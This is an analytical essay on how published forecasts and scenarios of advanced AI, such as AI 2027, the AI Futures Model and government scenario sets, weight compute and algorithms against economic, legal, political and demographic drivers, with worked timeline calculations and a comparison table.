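# Overweighting technical drivers in published scenarios of advanced AI

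## What drives a forecast of advanced AI, and how a driver's weight is measured

Forecasts of advanced AI predict when machines will match or pass people at most intellectual work, and what will follow. Most published forecasts start from growing computing power and improving algorithms, and leave money, law, politics and population in the background. *AI 2027*, a widely read month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on "extrapolating straight lines on compute scaleups, algorithmic improvements, and benchmark performance". Extrapolating those trends would not have predicted the events of June 12, 2026, when, as Fortune (2026) reported, a U.S. export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every user.

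A driver is a factor that affects the outcome being forecast. The technical drivers are compute (the computing power that companies use to train and run AI) and progress in algorithms (the methods that turn compute into performance). The non-technical drivers are economic, legal, political and demographic factors. The evidence is mixed on whether forecasters give technical drivers too much weight. Several past technology forecasts were wrong because of politics, cost or population change, but most recent forecasts of AI capabilities predicted slower progress than occurred.

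### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or when, with a probability or a range. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that an AI able to replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Quoting only the 2032 date leaves out this wide range.

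A scenario describes one possible future in detail and may have no probability attached. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, defines a scenario as "one alternative image of how the future can unfold" and reserves the word "forecast" for a projection that someone has labelled most likely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI policy, describes scenarios as combinations of parameters at particular values. For example, combining three timelines to human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe gives nine scenarios, and a planner can test a policy against all nine without deciding which will come true.

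*AI 2027* is both an illustrative scenario and a forecast. It presents "one of many possible futures" but also states that the team's "goal is predictive accuracy". In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on large matters, such as the date and the government's involvement, and then filled in details that it knew to be improbable. He recalled that the team gave the specific goals of its fictional AI a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

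Lifland also described a problem with writing a scenario month by month. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely development will never include one, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events. Export bans, financial crises and election upsets also seem unlikely in any given month but much more likely over several years. So a step-by-step scenario tends to leave out non-technical shocks even when its writers take them seriously, while it keeps steady growth in compute, which is the most likely development every month.

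A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which rules out, for example, a government slowdown. In an invented example, a conditional forecast gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030, a slowdown has a 30% chance, and the milestone's chance under a slowdown is 20%. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48%. The 60% is correct under its condition, but a reader who forgets the condition will overestimate the milestone's chance.

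### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *AI 2027* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its fictional model Agent-1 at 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many. If better algorithms also let Agent-1 get as much out of one operation as GPT-4 got out of five, Agent-1 would perform as if it had been trained with GPT-4's methods and 200 × 5 = 1,000 times GPT-4's compute.

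Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of training compute. The AI Futures Project, for instance, models its main index of AI ability so that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. On this scale, a one-off shock looks small. If an export rule halved the chips in the example, the factor of 1,000 would drop to 500. That is a loss of 0.3 out of three powers of ten, or a tenth of the distance.

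A lasting slowdown in the growth of compute is another matter, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows why. The paper's subject is the time horizon: the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Call the time horizon Y, training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A. The paper assumes that Y depends only on effective compute, Y = F(A·C). Compute then enters a second time, because better algorithms come out of experiments, and experiments use compute as well (E):

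dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, with β and λ positive.

Dividing by A gives a rate of algorithmic improvement proportional to E^λ / A^β, which can stay constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. When training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute therefore grows at g(1 + λ/β). If g halves permanently, the algorithmic part of that growth eventually halves too. The paper concludes that growth in time horizon is causally proportional to growth in compute. The equation for A comes from the economics of ideas and is an assumption about AI research, so the exact proportion is less reliable than the direction.

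### Four groups of non-technical drivers, and a blurred border

Economic drivers include investment, prices and customer demand. For example, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that published a set of AI scenarios in 2025, expects that a worldwide recession would make it harder for AI developers to raise money for growth. Legal drivers are laws, licences, export rules and court decisions. One example is the Trump administration's 2026 framework for developers of the most capable models. Its force depends on more than its wording, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that it is voluntary in name only.

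Political drivers are elections, public opinion and rivalry between states. An extreme example would be a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based. Demographic drivers are the size, age, skills and migration of populations. The closest the AI literature comes to an example is labour supply. The AI Futures Project lists recruiting pipelines, along with chip production, investment and energy, among the limits that could slow AI progress.

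Compute is partly a non-technical driver, because somebody has to pay for it. An interactive model from the research institute Epoch AI calculates the physical compute available each year from training investment and hardware prices, then adjusts for algorithms. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company OpenBrain has compute costs of $40 billion and revenue of $35 billion in 2026, and needs 6 gigawatts of power at peak. The forecast growth in compute therefore depends on investors to cover the gap, utilities to deliver the electricity, and officials to grant building permits. In the same scenario, export rules and weak government support hold China to about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute.

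One event can both slow and speed up the growth of compute. The Centre for Future Generations expects a Taiwan crisis to hinder that growth, but also to make an AI arms race between the United States and China more likely. Its definition of such a race includes government projects of more than $10 billion, which could increase compute.

To judge a forecast, readers need to see its non-technical drivers. If investment is an explicit variable, they can ask what happens if investors retreat. An extrapolation of past compute growth also depends on investors, but the assumption that they will keep investing as before is unstated.

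### What AI can do, how much people use it, and what it changes

Forecasts of advanced AI can be about feasibility, adoption, or effects on the economy and society. Feasibility is whether AI could do a task, even if nobody uses it for that. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and firms use a technology. Effects on the economy and society include changes in jobs, growth and security. The Centre for Future Generations gives a measurable example of each: AI that can speed up AI research at least threefold, even if nobody deploys it; a billion weekly users; and a rise in U.S. unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI.

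A driver can have little effect on what AI is able to do but a large effect on its social consequences. A rule that only licensed doctors may prescribe drugs, for example, hardly affects what AI can diagnose, but it limits what clinics use AI for and may determine whether AI changes the number of working doctors at all. Some made-up probabilities show how the weights of drivers shift between forecasting what AI can do and forecasting its use. If AI has a 90% chance of being able to do a job by 2035, and employers who could use it have a 30% chance of doing so on a large scale, large-scale use has a 27% chance. Certainty that AI will be able to do the job would raise that to 30%, while doubling the chance that employers adopt it would raise it to 54%.

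Adoption also affects AI capabilities. Sales help pay for chips, so weak adoption can slow the growth of compute and, a few years later, of capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations nevertheless treats both adoption and job loss as results of other parameters, mainly what AI can do, and leaves them out of the nine parameters it uses to build its scenarios. This simplification is reasonable for scenarios about security policy, but it means that price, law and habit cannot independently affect how many people use AI.

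Even when a forecast concerns only feasibility, its wording can shift the date by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines could outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. Because an occupation is a set of tasks, no assumption about compute explains the 69-year gap.

### Six treatments of a driver

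The treatment of a driver is how a document's authors handle it. Six treatments recur:

- Modelled: the driver is a variable that moves the result. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy, computes investment, consumption and automation together.
- Adjusted for afterwards: the author runs a model and then shifts its answer by judgement. For a superhuman coder (an AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply), Lifland's *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030.
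- Branch point: the story splits on the driver. In *AI 2027* a committee votes on whether to race on or slow down, and each choice has its own ending.
- Fixed by assumption: the AI Futures Project's 2026 dates presuppose that no government slows AI down.
- Mentioned only: the Centre for Future Generations lists a global economic crisis and a public backlash, then builds its scenarios from other parameters.
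- Absent: none of the parameters that the Centre for Future Generations lists is demographic.

Forecasters' own accounts of how they treated a driver can mislead. The supplementary materials to the AI Futures Project's forecasts implied that the group was adjusting for non-technical slowdowns. In 2026 the group conceded that its members "hadn't thought much about this" in practice, and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The published dates therefore did not fully allow for politics.

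The list also does not rank drivers by weight. The vote in *AI 2027* decides whether humanity survives, though no equation produces it, while a modelled driver may barely change the result. Climate researchers often start with non-technical drivers. In the IPCC's (2007) terminology, storylines describe "socio-political-economic drivers of change", and they often underpin the quantitative projections.

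### Overweighting

Forecasters overweight a driver when they give it more weight in a document than its share in deciding the outcome. The weight in the document is easier to measure than that share, at least when there is a model, because one can vary the driver and see how much the forecast changes. The AI Futures Project published something close to this when its median for a superhuman coder moved about five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. It attributed about two years of the shift to a smaller effect of AI on its own development, and about one year each to slower projected growth in compute and staff, the compute that experiments need, and revised parameter estimates. The figure for compute and staff may include the effects of investment and hiring, but the breakdown doesn't list laws, elections or recessions separately.

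It is much harder to establish how much a driver contributes to the outcome, because we cannot rerun history without it. Hindsight helps somewhat. In its 2026 review, the AI Futures Project found that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but that the story's main political prediction for mid-2026, that China's leadership would pool the country's AI projects, had apparently not come true. However, a missed political prediction shows that politics is hard to foresee, not that it has little influence.

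A forecast can also get the date wrong without giving its drivers the wrong weights. The researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally put human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster growth in compute and algorithms that actually occurred. Davidson may have chosen sound drivers and only set their values too low. Part of the unexpected growth may also have had economic causes, since companies have to buy compute.

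Before the outcome is known, forecasters can estimate a driver's weight only by analogy. They normally look for a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate, but Convergence Analysis argues that many questions about AI risk have no clear one. Forecasters usually compare AI with earlier technologies instead. These are probably a fair guide to adoption and social effects, where firms, regulators and voters will again make many of the decisions, but they are a poorer guide to feasibility, because no earlier technology did a growing share of the research on its own successors.

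## How models built on compute and algorithms reach a date

Forecasters who estimate when an AI ability will become feasible mostly start with how much computing it requires, project how much AI companies will have each year, and take the first year in which the projection reaches the requirement. Over four decades, their models have changed mainly in what they base the requirement on and in how strongly they assume AI speeds up its own development.

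### From the brain to the benchmark

Early forecasters estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of operations a human brain performs per second. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. By the AI Futures Project's account, Moravec in 1988 expected human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil settled on 2029 in 1999, and since 2001 Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

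In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on "biological anchors", which was based on the compute it would take to train a human brain rather than run one. Cotra also allowed for algorithmic progress by using effective compute. The median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. However, a compute requirement can only date when such AI becomes feasible, not when it has that impact on society.

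Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research, which brings better AI sooner. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. The share of tasks that AI does, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines how much research gets done. An equation like the one shown earlier for the algorithmic multiplier A turns that research into better algorithms, which raise effective compute and let AI do more of the tasks. Davidson's original settings produced the 2040 date mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's *GATE* sets the effective compute requirement in the same way, lets economic growth feed back into investment, and gives 2034 with its median settings.

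By 2025 the AI Futures Project judged that measurements of actual AI systems had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its models therefore extrapolate performance on tests.

### From fifteen minutes to one month

In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement that explains the dates in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

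Their simpler method extends a trend in time horizons found by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. In March 2025 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between two METR measurements, about seven months over 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months since 2024. The more recent figure was based on few data points.

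Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of one work-month, or about 167 hours. The number of doublings is

log₂(167 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 9.4,

and 9.4 × 4.5 ≈ 42 months, which leads to September 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered faster-than-exponential ("superexponential") growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a geometric series, and the total is

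4.5 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 28 months,

or July 2027. Their argument for this curve is that a person who can handle a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, while the step from one day to two days is harder. Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a 45% chance each and growth slower than exponential 10%. Jurkovic's split was 50, 40 and 10.

The required time horizon is a guess. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work-months. Lifland's was ten work-years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work at an AI company and its human testers did not know the codebases well. With a ten-year requirement, the exponential curve takes 73 months and ends in April 2031, while the superexponential curve takes 37 months and ends in April 2028. The choice of requirement therefore affects the date much more on the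 exponential curve.

The forecasters then add about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than the ones METR can test. A larger correction allows for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Because the forecasters attribute half of all AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, overall progress would gradually accelerate to (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times its 2024 pace by the time such a coder exists. With all three corrections, Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

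### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts with a guess at when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, METR's test of realistic AI research tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human would in eight hours. The forecasters then list what such an AI would still lack and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

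| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interlocking projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
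| Simple sum, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model draws each gap at random from a wide range, adds the draws, shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and repeats this thousands of times. Although this differs from simply adding the medians, the sums of the medians still show why FutureSearch's forecast was years later. The evidence behind most rows is thin. For instance, to estimate the gap for vague instructions, Lifland combined several guessed ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

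### Where non-technical drivers enter

Lifland and Jurkovic hold most legal and political drivers fixed by assumption. They assume no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Their forecast therefore excludes a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a licensing law strict enough to delay a training run.

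The gaps model includes investment and hiring only as scheduled slowdowns. Compute growth halves from 2029 because companies would find it hard to keep raising their spending at the old rate, and progress from human researchers halves from about 2028 as hiring slows. The start dates matter as much as the size of the cuts. In the example above, a one-month requirement on the exponential curve is met in September 2028, before compute growth slows, so that slowdown has no effect on the date. With a ten-year requirement, 27 months of progress would remain in January 2029. If compute supplies half of progress and its growth halves, progress slows to three quarters of its earlier pace, and those 27 months become 36, a delay of nine months.

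Lifland measured something similar in May 2025, when new schedules for compute and staff replaced the old ones. The median did not move in the time-horizon model. In the gaps model, the new compute schedule added two months and the new staff schedule added four.

Factors outside the models enter the forecast only through judgement. After running the models, the forecasters gave an "all-things-considered" forecast that also allows for "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". The table gives the median years from April 2025, with 80% ranges for the final forecast.

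| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Gaps model | All things considered | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2–3 years |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 1 year |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | 1 year |

The last column can only be an upper limit on the weight these forecasters gave to politics and the economy, because the shift also covers doubts about the models. Lifland later explained the move from 2028 to 2030 as an instinct to allow for unknown unknowns, and the supplement does not give the share of any shift that came from geopolitics or the economy. The forecast also excluded war, government slowdowns and supply shocks, so it is unclear how much geopolitics could still affect the date. A recession would still count, and so would an arms race, which could bring the date forward.

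### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, much of it about the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting point. On this curve, even an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025 would reach an infinite horizon by December 2028. Someone who ran the code with that starting point found that the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median slipped to 2035. The model assigned no uncertainty to the 10% figure, even though that figure largely determined the result.

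titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A further complaint was that the speed-up from AI research assistance, run backwards to 2022, implied a much larger change in the pace of progress than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30%. And the curve that the supplement fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

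titotal's critique lists economic growth, regulation, total investment and public uptake among the factors missing from the model, but does not recommend adding them. It argues that this would require forecasting each factor and estimating how they interact, when METR's trend had only 11 data points and the model already had more adjustable parameters than those could support. Adding a variable for regulation might make the model look more complete without making it more accurate.

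Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model well, and they withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They kept the superexponential curve, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also defended publishing the model as the least bad one available, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland at first doubted that the critique would change the group's median much, but later added that it might.

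The criticism of the curve is sound. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled setting the 10% figure because it seemed "roughly reasonable". But this doesn't show that the true date is late. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never, with most within ten years.

### What later versions changed

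Lifland had prepared a revised version of the 2025 model before the critique appeared. It used a range instead of a single value for how much the doubling time shrinks, and it made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons. The largest change concerned diminishing returns. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would go on improving twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland explained on AXRP that this ignores how researchers use up the easy discoveries. Correcting it moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon model and eight months later in the gaps model. All the changes together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the gaps model's from December 2028 to March 2030.

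The forecasters also later found a programming error. In a typical case, the model was supposed to assume that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code produced 3.06. The error had made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole structure with the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and research staff, the current trend in time horizons, and a number of parameters that are partly guesses. The model works through three stages:

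- In the coding stage, compute and staff produce better software, and AI takes over a growing share of coding until it reaches the "automated coder", an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster and more numerous.
- In the research stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher.
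- In the last stage AI improves itself without human researchers, and the model estimates how quickly it goes on to surpass people in general.

Each tenfold gain in software efficiency brings m tenfold gains in research taste, and each further tenfold gain in efficiency requires β tenfold increases in accumulated research. If m is larger than β, progress in the last stage accelerates even without new chips, which happens in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before.

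Economic drivers enter this structure through the projections of compute and staff. The forecasters set these in advance, so a fall in AI revenue within a simulation does not reduce the compute the company can buy. The projections are also easy to neglect. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, noted that nobody had updated them since December, although Halstead now expected more spending on data centres.

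The August revision changed how the model sets the requirement for an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on time horizons because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For a simple version, Kokotajlo chose a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

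This calculation is also sensitive to the uplift figure, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between the factor of 4 from an Anthropic staff survey and the 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR study, which METR thought was too low. If uplift is 1.2, uplift minus 1 has to grow 95-fold and the date moves to May 2029.

The group also added a version based on revenue. They fit a curve between AI capability and the leading AI company's sales, then guess the level of sales at which an automated coder will exist. Because this version uses revenue as an indicator of capability, it still does not show what would happen to capability if customers stopped paying. The group also added a simulation of the leading model's training run to estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute.

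The forecasts have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the three co-authors' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

### Technical doubts against outside factors

The forecasters' technical uncertainties change the date more than their allowance for the outside world does. In April 2025, Jurkovic and FutureSearch ran the same gaps model with different technical inputs and got 2027 and 2032. That five-year difference is larger than any shift in the table of forecasts above.

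Changing only the shape of the growth curve has a comparable effect. With Lifland's median inputs, the 2025 time-horizon model gives a date of January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential, a difference of 20 months. In the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Kokotajlo added that if the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 persists, even exponential growth leads to an automated coder by 2030.

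In December 2025, Lifland made a smaller adjustment, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data, neither of which is an economic, legal or political factor.

However, this comparison measures how much weight the forecasters gave to outside factors, which may differ from how much those factors matter. The forecasters had excluded the largest shocks by assumption and chose the size of the remaining adjustment by intuition. A fairer test would be to add a non-technical driver to the model and measure how far the date moves.

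*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does this with a company's budget, using OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030. Under that projection, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The paper assumes that growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, and projects that a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon and more of its growth falls in the slow years.

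The seven-year delay is longer than the shift from any of the technical changes above. The estimate assumes that compute is the only input to research on algorithms, which rules out AI researchers making up for a shortage of chips. The researchers checked the link between compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since models in the same family share algorithms and differ only in compute. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute over about four powers of ten, with some flattening at the top. This supports the claim that more compute lengthens time horizons when algorithms stay fixed. It doesn't test the claim that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly, and much of the seven-year delay depends on that claim.

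In the earlier example of a ten-year requirement, halving compute growth from 2029 delays the date by nine months if algorithms keep improving as before, and by 27 months if algorithmic progress halves too. The AI Futures Model falls between these cases because its research depends on both compute for experiments and coding labour, including AI labour. How much an investment slump delays the forecast date therefore depends largely on how well AI labour can substitute for missing chips.

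## What published scenarios include and what they leave out

The models in the previous section produce a date. Scenarios describe the world around such a date, so they have more room for recessions, laws, elections and public anger. Most include some of these, but usually as consequences of better AI and less often as reasons why AI arrives earlier or later.

### Thirteen documents compared

The table below compares thirteen documents from 2023 to 2026. Each one either gives a date for an AI milestone or describes a world with advanced AI, in words or numbers. Their authors include AI forecasters, civil servants, think-tank researchers and economists, because comparing only AI forecasters would make any habit they share look more common than it is. The thirteen are still a selection, so the counts below do not describe the whole literature.

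*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Britain's Government Office for Science wrote the five scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023 and published five new ones, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, presents a policy plan as a scenario. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses economic models, as does *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) model AI that keeps improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises their assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

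The entries shorten the names of the six treatments. Where authors build their scenarios from a list of uncertainties, the entries describe that list, because it determines how the scenarios differ. A driver counts as a branch point if its value varies between scenarios. An asterisk marks a factor that the authors treat mainly as a result of AI, and a dash marks a cell with no code, which is different from "absent".

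| Document | Compute and algorithms | Economic | Legal | Political | Demographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Fixed | Left to respondents |
| Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) | Modelled | Fixed, then adjusted | Fixed | Fixed, then adjusted | Absent |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | Modelled | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Absent |
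| *GATE* (2025) | Modelled | Modelled | – | – | – |
| Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) | Modelled | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* | Fixed | Modelled | – | – | Modelled |
| RAND | Branch | Modelled | – | – | – |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Modelled | Fixed | Mentioned | Mentioned* | Absent |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Modelled | Fixed | Fixed | Branch* | Absent |
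| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Modelled | Modelled* | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Centre for Future Generations (2025) | Branch | Mentioned | Branch | Branch | Absent |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Branch | Branch | Fixed | Branch | Absent |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Branch | Branch | Fixed | Branch | Absent |

Technical drivers enter a calculation or vary between scenarios in eleven of the thirteen documents. Economic drivers do so in six, political drivers in four, and legal and demographic drivers in one each. No document with a code in the legal or political column calculates the effect of such a driver on its main result. The closest attempt is the AI Futures Project's simulation of policies that restrict compute, which does not affect its published dates.

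The researcher survey barely fits the scheme. Respondents gave dates assuming that science would continue without major disruption, and each weighed other factors without reporting how. Their median date therefore includes some allowance for economics and law, but its size is unknown.

The two economic studies take the technology as given and calculate its economic effects, whereas most AI forecasters predict the technology and take the economy as given. RAND compares an "Agent World", in which general AI may emerge, with a "Tool World" of narrow systems that make people more productive. It simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 and estimates that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. The Stanford study divides the world into regions and follows several generations of people at once to calculate how advanced AI would affect trade, inequality and government budgets.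 *GATE* is unusual because it calculates the technology and the economy together.

One reader assigned these codes, and a second might disagree about several. The boundary between the columns also shifts. The Government Office for Science put limits on compute under ownership and access in its 2023 set but moved them to capability in 2026, so the same chip shortage went from being classed as partly economic to being classed as technical. The codes also do not rank drivers by weight.

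### How the Centre for Future Generations cut its list

The Centre for Future Generations first collected parameters that could alter major decisions about AI, such as where billions in investment go. It reports 25, but its published lists contain 22: nine core parameters, ten "upstream" ones that act through other parameters, and three "downstream" ones that result from them. The centre kept only the nine core parameters, so that each would add variation of its own.

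This rule removed most of the broad social factors. It excluded public backlash, a global economic crisis and the 2024 US presidential election as upstream causes. The centre defined public backlash as more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It reasoned that a backlash would matter by making an international treaty or a halt to larger training runs more likely, and a treaty was already one of the nine parameters. The rule also excluded fast uptake and job loss as results of other parameters. Yet the threshold for fast uptake, a billion weekly users, did not require AI much more advanced than that of 2025. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

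Four of the remaining nine parameters concern what AI can do and whether people can control it: useful agents, automated AI research, safeguards against misuse, and a way to keep AI aligned with its developers' goals when humans can no longer judge its work. Three concern competition: whether the United States leads China by less than a year, whether one developer is far ahead, and whether anyone can download powerful models. The last two are an arms race between the American and Chinese governments and a multilateral safety agreement.

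Treating each parameter as true or false gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise make AI a top security priority. This rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, and ensures that no scenario has an arms race before AI research is automated. However, governments can race to build something that does not exist yet, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

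The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ in whether automated research makes progress fast and whether one developer dominates. The centre's team developed them from about ten stories, which it revised with 20 outside experts.

Some of the discarded factors still appear in the stories. In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, a trade war between the United States and China makes data centres more expensive, and analysts consider an American recession overwhelmingly likely. By late 2026, shortages of data and investment together keep companies from training ever larger models. Readers cannot tell how much of the slowdown comes from the recession, because no version of Plateau combines the same data shortage with a healthy economy.

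The centre handles compute similarly. Compute in the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Take-off, the fastest scenario, and growth slows over the years. The centre then adjusts the curves by hand for certain events. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan slows growth in one ending, and a major AI accident in 2028 slows it in two others. Political events therefore change the pace of AI in this set, but the centre chose the size of each change.

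### Six uncertainties under three technological trajectories

The Government Office for Science used a related method for its 2023 scenarios. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors that are hard to predict. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes for compatibility, kept the 13 coherent combinations, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative.

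In 2026 the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The office scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 within the range it considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much more capable than that of 2026.

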